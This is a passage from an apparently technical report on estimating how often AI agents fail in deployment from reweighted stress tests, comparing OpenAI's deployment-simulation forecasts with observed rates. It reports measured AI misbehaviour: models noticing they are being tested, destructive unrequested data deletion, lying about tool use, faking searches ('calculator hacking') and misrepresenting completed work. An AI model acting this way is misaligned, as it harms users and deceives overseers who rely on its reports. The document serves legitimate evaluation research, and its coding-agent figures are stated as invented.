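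The classifier and rewritten instructions for the auditor together reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the new instructions alone. Drastic actions that nobody had requested also became less common for several models. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this decline was probably because the temptations now came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them.

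A score can fall in this way without the model becoming safer. To fail, an agent has to notice the opportunity and then take it, so $f(s)$ is the probability of noticing multiplied by the probability of acting once it has noticed. The rewrite reduced the probability of noticing. That improves the estimate if real opportunities are equally inconspicuous, but the older, cruder scenario was more accurate if an agent in deployment would run into them directly.

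Another argument against filtering by plausibility is that real deployments are often bizarre. People leave coding agents running unsupervised overnight in loops that repeat the same prompt until every test passes. They write system prompts in emphatic capital letters. Software bugs trap agents in repetitive reasoning while they still have access to tools. A scenario in which an agent faces relentless pressure and no supervision may therefore look like a clumsy test and yet describe ordinary use. Ordinary conversations can also look like tests. When OpenAI's detector misclassified production conversations as evaluations, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

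Anthropic's incidents strengthen this objection. A realism filter might well reject an exercise that is described as having no internet access but has it, and in which the target vanishes and the abort command does nothing. Rejection sets $q(s)$ to zero, so if the situation does occur in deployment, it becomes part of the uncovered share.

Both sides have a point, because realism can mean two things. A scenario should not give the agent false signs that it is in a test, since those change $f(s)$. The scenario's frequency in real use is $p(s)$, which is better estimated from a labelled sample of logs than from anyone's sense of what is plausible. An evaluator who has these frequencies can keep a strange scenario and give it a small weight. Petri's scores can't serve as deployment rates, because their absolute values depend on a mix of scenarios that Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

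### Extrapolating past the test

Some methods forecast failures that never occurred in the test. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed one that gives every test input a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful answer. It plots the highest scores on a scale where they form a nearly straight line, then extends that line to the size of the deployment. An evaluator might hope that this also covers situations missing from the test.

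Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast's error into three terms. One is random noise, another reflects curvature in the tail of the scores, and the third appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set happens to lack. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction, but the missing kind of input always pushes it too low. An earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, also describes the missing kind as offsetting a built-in tendency to overpredict.

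In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. When the test set had none, the line used for the forecast described only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also used real WildChat prompts flagged as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Some of that error could come from curvature, since the test and deployment prompts came from the same pool.

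If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model, fine-tuning it until its worst scores follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training data must include the rare kind of input, so the method can't be used for situations nobody has thought of.

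They also prove that two score distributions can be as close as you like by common measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. The error in the average failure rate can't exceed $U$, so a good overall match is more reassuring for the average than for the worst case.

### What to do about the uncovered share

An evaluator who knows that 0.5% of traffic has no matching scenario can assume that this traffic behaves like the most similar class that has one. Sachdeva and colleagues call this extrapolation and note that its accuracy depends on how good the guess is. If the uncovered episodes in the coding example most resemble stratum B, where deletion has a clear scope and the agent fails 1% of the time, they would add 5 failures per 100,000, for a total of 54.

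The single figure hides how much the guess matters. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace it with a limit on how fast failure rates can change between similar situations:

$$|f(s) - f(s')| \le L\, d(s,s').$$

Here $d$ is a distance between situations, such as the number of features in which they differ, and $L$ is the largest change in failure rate per unit of distance. Each tested class gives a range for the uncovered class's failure rate, and the evaluator takes the intersection of these ranges. The table uses only stratum B, at a distance of one feature.

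| Assumption about the uncovered 0.5% | Deployment rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Same failure rate as B | 54 |
| Within 5 percentage points of B | 49 to 79 |
| Within 30 percentage points of B | 49 to 204 |
| None | 49 to 549 |

Khan and colleagues suggest varying $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Small values are hard to defend for agents. In the earlier example with eight combinations of features, adding just one feature, an unclear scope, to reachable credentials and an overridable check raised the failure rate from 10% to 40%. Anthropic's incidents also suggest that the dangerous gaps in testing are combinations of features, for which the nearest tested class is a poor guide.

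The evaluator can avoid the guess by narrowing the target. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that change the quantity being estimated to one the data can support, and cautions that the result is then an estimate of something different. The evaluator would report about 49 failures per 100,000 episodes "of the kinds tested, which make up 99.5% of traffic". A developer can also make deployment match the narrower target, for instance by requiring human approval whenever an episode falls outside the tested classes. Sachdeva and colleagues found that a related approach, limiting how often a system enters its blind spots, was particularly effective in their experiments.

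When a scenario's natural frequency is unknown, as in Anthropic's replication, the evaluator should report only the conditional rate, which here is 82% of 150 runs for this scenario and this model. The evaluator can also state how common the scenario would have to be to matter. A situation with an 82% failure rate would have to occur in about one episode in 1,700 to contribute as much as the coding agent's entire estimate of 49 per 100,000.

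Once reviewers have found the uncovered episodes, the best remedy is usually to add new scenarios, which takes little work. If the evaluator rebuilds 100 randomly chosen uncovered episodes as tests and the agent fails none of them, the upper bound on the failure rate for uncovered episodes is 3% by the $3/n$ rule. These episodes make up 0.5% of traffic, so they add at most 15 failures per 100,000, and the range shrinks from 49–549 to 49–64.

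## Checking the estimate against what deployment shows

The coding agent's estimated rate of 49 failures per 100,000 episodes is a forecast, so real use can prove it wrong. The estimate depends on the natural frequencies, the conditional failure rates and the judge, so comparing it with an observed rate tests all three at once. Developers can make some comparisons before release, using a type of failure or a model whose failure rate they can already observe.

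### Before release

The developer can start with a milder failure that is common enough to count. Suppose the coding agent changes files outside its task in about 0.5% of ordinary episodes. A representative sample of 10,000 episodes would contain about 50 cases, which gives the rate to within about 14%. The developer then rescores the stress-test transcripts for this failure and reweights them. If the result is 1.5% instead of 0.5%, something is wrong with the weights, the scenarios or the judge, and the same fault probably affects the estimate for destroyed data.

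Agreement between the estimated and observed rates is weaker evidence than disagreement. Most of the milder failures may come from ordinary work, while many of the severe ones come from cleanup tasks with unclear scope, so the rates could agree even if the estimate is wrong for those tasks. Comparing the two rates within each stratum helps when there are enough cases.

The developer can also run the stress test on an older model whose deployment rate is known, using natural frequencies that should come from that model's traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this kind of check for deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with the rates recorded in use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

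### After release

Once the agent is in use, the developer draws a random sample of real episodes, applies the same judge with the same instructions, and compares the failure rate with the forecast. At a rate of 49 failures per 100,000 episodes, a sample of about 200,000 would contain 100 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%.

Using the same judge makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides any errors they share. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise both from 49 to about 149 per 100,000, and missed failures would lower both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that its judge for coding agents recognized 97.6% of severe cases in repeated readings of 21 real transcripts. When OpenAI removed a case's category from the judge's instructions, the judge rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe. People therefore need to read some of the real episodes,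 including ones the judge passed.

The forecast and the observed rate also have to cover the same system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecasts left out safeguards that operate outside the model, so OpenAI expected lower rates in production than it had forecast. It never made a fair comparison, because by the next release it had changed its simulation pipeline too much to compare the old forecasts with the new production rates. A developer who expects to improve the pipeline should keep the old version for scoring old forecasts.

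Checking a reweighted estimate stratum by stratum takes less work and is more informative than checking only the total. A million real episodes should include about 1,000 in stratum C, the cleanups of unclear scope, and the forecast implies 200 failures among them. Judging only those 1,000 episodes would measure C's failure rate to within about 6% of its value. If only 50 of them fail, the test scenarios were more likely to provoke failures than the real situations, and more accurate natural frequencies would not fix the estimate.

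### Scoring a forecast

Being wrong by 10 per 100,000 matters little if the true rate is 300, and a great deal if it is 2. Williams and colleagues therefore report most of their results as a symmetric multiplicative error,

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r$ the observed rate. A forecast of 5 and a forecast of 20 both have an error of 2 if the observed rate is 10. The ratio is undefined when a count is zero, so they replace $K$ failures in $N$ responses with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. No failures in 200,000 responses then becomes 0.25 per 100,000. For very rare failures, the added half can determine the score.

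Some of the error is always chance. If the forecast rests on $k_1$ failures and the observed rate on $k_2$, the ratio of the two will stay within a factor of

$$\exp\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1}+\frac{1}{k_2}}\right)$$

about 90% of the time when the true rates are equal. This is the formula behind a chart in which OpenAI separates errors that could be noise from errors that probably are not. With 10 failures on each side the factor is 2.1, and with 100 it is 1.26.

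For a reweighted forecast, this formula should use the effective number of failures, which for the coding agent is 8.4, rather than the raw count of 103. Even if the developer later observes a million real episodes, any rate between about 28 and 87 per 100,000 would be consistent with the forecast of 49. Using the raw count would wrongly narrow that range to about 41 to 58.

For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast:

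$$-\left[K\ln \hat r + (N-K)\ln(1-\hat r)\right].$$

Lower is better, and on average the true rate gets the best score. For small rates, the penalty per response exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about

$$r\ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - (r-\hat r).$$

This score gives common failures far more influence than rare ones. In the GPT-5.4 study, the forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 4.6, about 3.5 times the forecast. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 and the observed rate was 322.3, about 2.5 times the forecast. By the formula, the error for fabricated facts affects the score about 40 times as much, even though it is smaller in multiplicative terms. An evaluator concerned with rare, severe actions should report the multiplicative error for each of them, because a large error in a rare category would barely change the average log-likelihood over all categories.

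### OpenAI's deployment-simulation study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They chose user messages at random and simulated only the next reply, because simulating several turns had brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. A GPT-5 judge labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about tools. The forecast for each kind was the share of simulated replies with that label. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

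Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation with observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The main comparison was with "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. They are the closest thing in the study to a stress test and were available for nine of the content categories. In 13 cases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts, so they predicted no change each time. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven,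 a much smaller lead.

Deployment simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average log-likelihood score was slightly worse. The table shows five of them, with all rates per 100,000 replies. A positive number in the last column means the simulation had the larger log-likelihood penalty.

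| Behavior | Simulation | No change | Observed | Extra penalty per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |

Over all 20 categories the extra penalties add up to +65, so the fabricated-facts category alone decided the outcome. OpenAI later described its judge as having lower precision, and suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false positives. The result is therefore closer to a tie than a loss for the simulation, but it still doesn't support preferring the simulation on average.

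The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group. However, a developer has more reason to worry about a rate that triples than about one that stays the same, and a no-change forecast can never predict an increase.

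The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 but the observed rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error, compared with a 3.2-fold error for the no-change forecast. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. A simulation can therefore reveal a behavior but still poorly estimate how often it occurs.

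### Replay errors and changing traffic

A forecast of this kind can fail because the replay differs from real use or because users have started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and $r(5.4)$ for the observed rate. Then

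$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right reflects the change in traffic, since the model and the replay environment are the same in both rates. The second reflects the replay environment, since the model and the traffic are the same. If one factor is 2 and the other is one half, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right, even though each error is a factor of two.

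The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies through different software from the production system, a problem it has since fixed.

Traffic still matters, because the median category varied more within a deployment than between models. The largest changes, above the 75th percentile, were greater between models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation within a deployment. The team had sampled conversations from long periods to even out seasonal effects, but concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have been better.

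An evaluator can separate the effect of changed traffic from the other errors without running the agent again. Suppose the developer forecast 49 failures per 100,000 episodes but observes 110 after release. New logs show that unclear cleanups make up 0.2% of episodes instead of 0.1%. Recomputing the weights with the new frequencies raises the estimate to 69. The change in traffic therefore explains a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of 1.6 to be explained by unrealistic scenarios, missing situations, judge errors and chance.

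### Simulated tools for coding agents

For coding agents, the language model that simulates the tools bases its outputs partly on the transcript of the original run. Williams and colleagues note that this lets it reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection, which often provoke misbehavior. The transcript helps less when the new agent acts differently from the original one.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic from inside OpenAI, it showed misaligned behavior at rates close to those recorded. OpenAI reports that the differences were just about within the error bars. This replay checks the method on an older model, as suggested above for stress tests.

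The simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. Severe actions are those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar magnitude when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This is the best evidence so far that such a forecast works for agents, but OpenAI does not give the monitored rates needed to score it.

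OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has larger counts. In 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the judge flagged severe actions by GPT-6 Astra in 34 and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. The ratio is 0.47, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.70, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 0.76% of the original traffic. Excluding every task where either model showed such signs barely changed the ratio. OpenAI warns that these rates describe its own employees' tasks and do not directly measure safety for outside users.

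Reweighting to match outside users' tasks could correct for some of that difference, if the tasks can be sorted into classes that occur both inside and outside OpenAI. The 34 flags would then be spread over several classes, so a few flags in a class that is common outside OpenAI could largely determine the estimate.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers without access to private traffic can replay public WildChat conversations instead. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply. The resulting estimates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

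Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, across categories whose rates span four orders of magnitude. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a rate is above or below a limit.

The six categories most closely tied to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, had multiplicative errors about 37 times those of the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so the sample contains few situations like those an agent meets in a long task. Reweighting WildChat toward long technical conversations might help a little, but it cannot add the tool use that the data lack.

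Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll report the largest increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. The judge has to know what the model believed to recognize that failure.

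### Predicting deployment rates from test scores

A developer with several past releases can try to skip natural frequencies and learn directly how test scores relate to deployment rates. Williams and colleagues tested this rival to weighting with the challenging prompts. For each category they fitted a line on logarithmic scales,

$$\log(\text{deployment rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{test score}) + \beta,$$

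where the test score is the share of unsafe answers. They used the scores and production rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then inserted GPT-5.4's score to get a forecast.

The method needs the same test and the same way of measuring deployment rates for every release. Two releases determine the line exactly, so they can't be used to check its fit, and three provide only a weak check. For violent wrongdoing, the published figures give a slope of about −0.6, more likely because three points are too few than because models with worse test scores do less harm in use.

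The line fails badly when a score is zero. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, while the three earlier models had scored between 7.7% and 16.3%. The smoothing rule turned the zero into a small positive score, far outside the range of the fitted data, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier scores were also zero, so they were of no use for estimating the slope. The forecast was 0.1, and the observed rate was 4.6.

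A simpler calibration needs only one earlier release. The developer runs the old and new models through the same procedure and applies the ratio to the old model's observed rate:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{observed rate}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\hat r_{\text{new}}}{\hat r_{\text{old}}}.$$

Any bias that multiplies both models' simulated rates by the same factor cancels in the calibrated forecast. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's observed rate was 56.0. Multiplying 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives a calibrated forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its observed rate of 63.4 than the simulated rate is.

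The next table compares the other forecasts for GPT-5.4 with this correction, applied after the fact to the published rates for the nine content categories. Each figure is the geometric mean of the multiplicative errors. The last column leaves out non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the two categories with a zero score.

| Forecast | All nine categories | Without zero scores |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to test scores | 2.9 | 1.6 |
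| No change | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Deployment simulation | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Deployment simulation, calibrated | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The calibration improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one unchanged, so one release is weak evidence for it. It could still help with a reweighted stress test, where biases from unrealistic scenarios may be large and similar for successive models. However, the testers must not have revised the scenarios until the old model failed, because that would inflate $\hat r_{\text{old}}$ and make the new model look too safe.

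### Evidence for reweighting itself

These results all support representative replay, which weights every sampled conversation equally. Williams and colleagues did not reweight the challenging prompts or any other stress test. OpenAI's later system cards also use representative replay.

Reichherzer et al. and others have compared weighted estimates with direct counts, but only for a model's answers to given prompts, so their comparisons don't test the natural frequencies. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared a reweighted stress-test rate with the rate later observed in deployment.

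The nearest result is a comparison of model rankings by Sheahan and Carroll. They had a judge look for any misaligned behavior in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated audits. The 11 models that appeared in both ranked in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. One explanation they offer is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations. Another is that common, minor failures largely determine Petri's overall scores. Under either explanation, two tests can rank models identically even if the failure rates they measure differ by a factor of a thousand.

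OpenAI could test the weights on data it already has. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of GPT-5.4's 700,000 sampled conversations, and these contain 80% of the hateful replies. OpenAI could draw 10,000 conversations, half from the flagged 2% and half from the rest, reweight the results and compare them with the rate of 39 per 100,000 found in the full set. The standard error would be about 13 per 100,000, compared with 20 for a plain sample of the same size. Most of that error would come from the fifth of hateful replies that the classifier missed.

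That experiment would not test handwritten scenarios, which are more likely to be wrong than the weights are. To test them, a developer would have to stress-test an agent already in use, reweight the results with frequencies from its logs, and count the same failures in a separate sample of those logs.

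## Recording the sampling design so that others can reweight

An outsider can recompute the coding agent's reweighted rate in a minute from the natural frequencies and the counts for each stratum, but not from the raw result of 103 failures in 1,000 episodes alone. The additional information fits on a page or two, but the testers have to record some of it while the test is running.

### What to log during the test

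The most important entry is each scenario's selection probability, the $q$ in the weight $p/q$, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the finished test. A scenario that appears once in 1,000 episodes may have had a probability of one in 1,000 or one in a million, which changes its weight a thousandfold. A scenario that never appears violates the support condition only if its probability was zero, and its absence doesn't show whether it was. If the testers change the probabilities partway through, each episode's record needs the probabilities in effect when the program drew it.

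Gao and colleagues' content-review system at Pinterest automatically logs each item's model version, score, threshold, decision and audit probability, along with whether its label came from routine review or an audit. The source of the label matters because two items that look identical can need very different weights if one was labelled in routine review and the other in an audit.

For generated scenarios, the log should include the generator's version, its full prompt and the random seed. In one environment built by Järviniemi and colleagues, a seed determined which transcripts the model had to review. They believe the choice of transcripts had a large effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but neither of their regressions included it. Liu and colleagues point out that providers can update a model without changing its identifier, so a version number may not be enough for a hosted model. Saving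 the generated scenarios avoids that problem.

The log should also cover scenarios that the testers discarded or revised, with the reason and whether anyone had seen results by then. Removing a scenario because its files won't load usually does little harm, but removing it because the agent behaved well makes the selection probability depend on the outcome, which no weight can correct. Järviniemi and colleagues report that some environments took around a dozen modifications before unsanctioned behavior appeared, and others only a couple. This outline is enough to warn readers, but they can't use it to correct a rate.

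Crashed episodes belong in the log for the same reason. About 6% of the samples in that study failed to complete. The team traced more than 95% of the error messages to problems with outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch a key, and concluded that most of these runs had stopped before the model wrote anything. In a test of destructive actions, the agent itself may cause some of the crashes. Suppose the coding agent's testers had started 600 episodes in stratum C, the cleanups of unclear scope, and 100 had crashed because the agent deleted something the test environment needed. The failure rate among the 500 completed episodes would still be 20%, but the true rate would be 200 in 600, or 33%.

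Every episode needs a scenario identifier. Without it, 10 scenarios run 50 times each look the same as 500 scenarios run once, and the standard error comes out far too small.

### What can wait until afterwards

Anyone with the log can compute the weights, apply or undo truncation, and work out the effective sample size. Someone can also estimate the natural frequencies later by labelling the deployment logs, as long as those logs still exist.

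Testers who keep the transcripts can replace the judge's labels later. They should still save the original labels, because the judge model may no longer be available when somebody wants to check them. The record also has to state how the testers counted unclear verdicts. Liu and colleagues' classifier was uncertain about 1,203 agent skills. Counting none of these as vulnerable gives the published rate of 26.1%, and counting all of them as vulnerable gives 29.9%. The team reviewed 50 of the uncertain skills by hand and found that 22 were vulnerable.

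Evaluators can choose the weights later, but they should set the rules for assigning them early. An evaluator who has already seen the failures could move one of the three in stratum B (deletion with a clear scope) to stratum C, which would lower the coding agent's estimate from 49 to about 40 per 100,000. Evaluators should therefore fix the definitions of the strata and any truncation rule, preferably before the first run, and record the date they did so.

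### A filled-in record

The table is a record for the coding-agent test. Like the results, the added details are invented.

| Item | Entry | When to record |
|---|---|---|
| Target deployment | Coding agent, outside users on paid plans, no approval needed for commands, October–December 2026 (UTC); rate per episode | Before |
| Failure | Agent deletes or overwrites data the user wanted to keep; blocked attempts don't count | Before |
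| Situations | A: task needs no deletion or overwriting. B: deletion with a clear scope. C: cleanup of unclear scope, with write access to an only copy | Before |
| Selection probabilities | Quotas of 200, 300 and 500 episodes; within each stratum, equal chances for all generated scenarios | During |
| Generator | Model and version, date, full prompt, seed, all generated scenarios | During |
| Discarded or revised | 31 drafts with missing files, removed before any run; none revised | During |
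| Agent | Model version, system prompt, tools, sampling settings | During |
| Runs | 1,000 scenarios, one run each; 1,000 started, 1,000 completed | During |
| Failures | A: 0 of 200. B: 3 of 300. C: 100 of 500 | During |
| Judge | Model, version and instructions; caught 57 of 60 known failures; no false alarms in 3,000 clean transcripts. People read all transcripts in A, the three failures in B and 20 of those in C, and agreed with the judge | Can wait if transcripts are kept |
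| Natural frequencies | A 97%, B 2.9%, C 0.1% of covered traffic, from 20,000 random episodes in July–September 2026 (19,303, 577 and 20); 95% interval for C 0.06% to 0.15% | Can wait if deployment logs are kept |
| Uncovered traffic | 100 of the same 20,000 episodes, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.4% to 0.6%) | Can wait if deployment logs are kept |
| Weights | A 4.85, B 0.097, C 0.002; no truncation | Can wait |
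| Precision | Effective sample size 212; effective number of failures 8.4; largest single contribution 20% | Can wait |

In a forecast, the traffic sample and the target deployment normally have different dates. A reader needs both dates to judge how much the traffic may have changed in between.

The result fits in one sentence:

> The agent destroyed data in 10.3% of 1,000 stress-test episodes. This corresponds to about 49 per 100,000 episodes in the 99.5% of traffic that the test covers (one-sided 95% interval: 0 to 2,080, treating the traffic shares as exact). The remaining 0.5% of traffic is untested and could add as many as 500 per 100,000.

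An error of ±17 leaves out any failures in ordinary work, though a developer may prefer to print "49 ± 17" because the wider interval looks embarrassing next to an estimate of 49.

### Reweighting the same results to another deployment

Suppose a hosting company wants to run the same agent overnight on its customers' storage. It expects 70% of episodes to fall in stratum A, 28% in B and 2% in C. With the record above, it can estimate its own rate without running the agent:

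$$0.70 \times 0 + 0.28 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.0068.$$

That is 680 failures per 100,000, about 14 times the developer's figure, with a standard error of about 165. The weights are now 3.5, 0.93 and 0.04. The effective sample size rises from 212 to 369 because the company's mix of tasks is closer to the test's. Even with the clean episodes in A, failures there could add up to another 1,040 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

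This calculation assumes that an unclear cleanup is as dangerous at the hosting company as in the developer's test. The company can check this if the developer records more about each episode than its stratum. Suppose the generator also made a user available to answer questions with a probability of 50%. In stratum C, the agent failed in 10 of 250 episodes with a user available and in 90 of 250 without one. Nobody answers questions overnight, so the company should use 36% for C instead of 20%. If availability makes no difference in B, the estimate rises to 1,000 per 100,000.

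The company could tell from the transcripts which episodes had a user available, but it would need the log to know that a program had assigned this at random. If the testers had removed the user only from their most provocative scenarios, the difference between 4% and 36% would partly be due to how provocative those scenarios were.

### How complete the published records are

Järviniemi and colleagues come closest to publishing a full sampling design. They have released the factor probabilities, the transcripts, their code, and the number of episodes for each model in each environment. They also list their departures from their preregistered plan, such as dropping three expensive models.

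Anyone who uses these probabilities also needs a second table, which shows where the team could not vary a factor. For instance, the spam-filter environment does not vary goal conflict. If the environment never contains a goal conflict, the probability of "no conflict" there is 1, not the 25% listed for the whole study, and using 25% would make the weights four times too large.

The appendix by Liu and colleagues is a good model for reporting weights because it gives the population share and sample share behind each one, so a reader can check the division. In a separate checklist, they list software versions, confidence thresholds and the collection date, and warn that a replication may differ by two to three percentage points. However, the appendix doesn't give a selection probability or weight for the rare vulnerability types that the team deliberately oversampled.

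OpenAI's preregistration shows why a record should keep its old versions. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses, scoring rule, measurement period and GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, without changing the rest of the plan. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

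After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was in the code for the forecasts from challenging prompts, and fixing it made that rival method look better. The other was a transcription error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's observed rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That rate served as the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4.

The paper reports results for all three versions. A negative number in the table means that the simulation had the smaller log-likelihood penalty, averaged over categories and expressed per 100,000 replies.

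| Version | Against no change | p-value | Against challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The transcription error accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2. Since the paper publishes the rates for each category, anyone can put 74 back into the formula and reproduce the earlier result. One wrong number out of 20 had made the simulation look better on average than assuming no change. The final p-value of 0.047 would normally count as significant, but Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

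A mistyped natural frequency could do the same to a reweighted rate. If stratum C's frequency were entered as 1% instead of 0.1%, the coding agent's estimate would be 229 per 100,000, and a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to doubt it.

The dates also seem inconsistent. The measurement period was meant to start seven days after release, and the sampled conversations start on March 12, which implies a release on March 5. But the paper places the March 6 registration before the release. Time zones may explain the difference, and including the time zone in the record would avoid this ambiguity.

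### What reporting rules ask for

Survey researchers have the most relevant disclosure rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects pollsters to disclose the population they studied, how they drew the sample, the dates, the sample size and the sampling error. They must also explain how they calculated the weights, including the variables and the source of the target figures. An evaluator who followed these rules would fill in much of the table above. The rules don't cover discarded scenarios or generator prompts, because pollsters sample real people instead of generating their respondents.

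Guidance for AI evaluation is newer and mostly concerns what models can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they start. If they refine a test in stages, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. These practices would all be useful for a reweighted rate. However, the guidance does not cover agentic evaluations, the interpretation of results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

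*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft, AI 800-2, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends stating objectives, reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, and qualifying claims suitably. A companion report, which NIST presents in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy over a wider population of similar questions. That distinction is a step toward naming a target, but the wider population still consists of test questions rather than real episodes.

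NIST is also drafting templates for public documentation of AI systems. The comment period closed on September 16, 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The templates are voluntary, but a developer who claims to follow them would have to meet their requirements.

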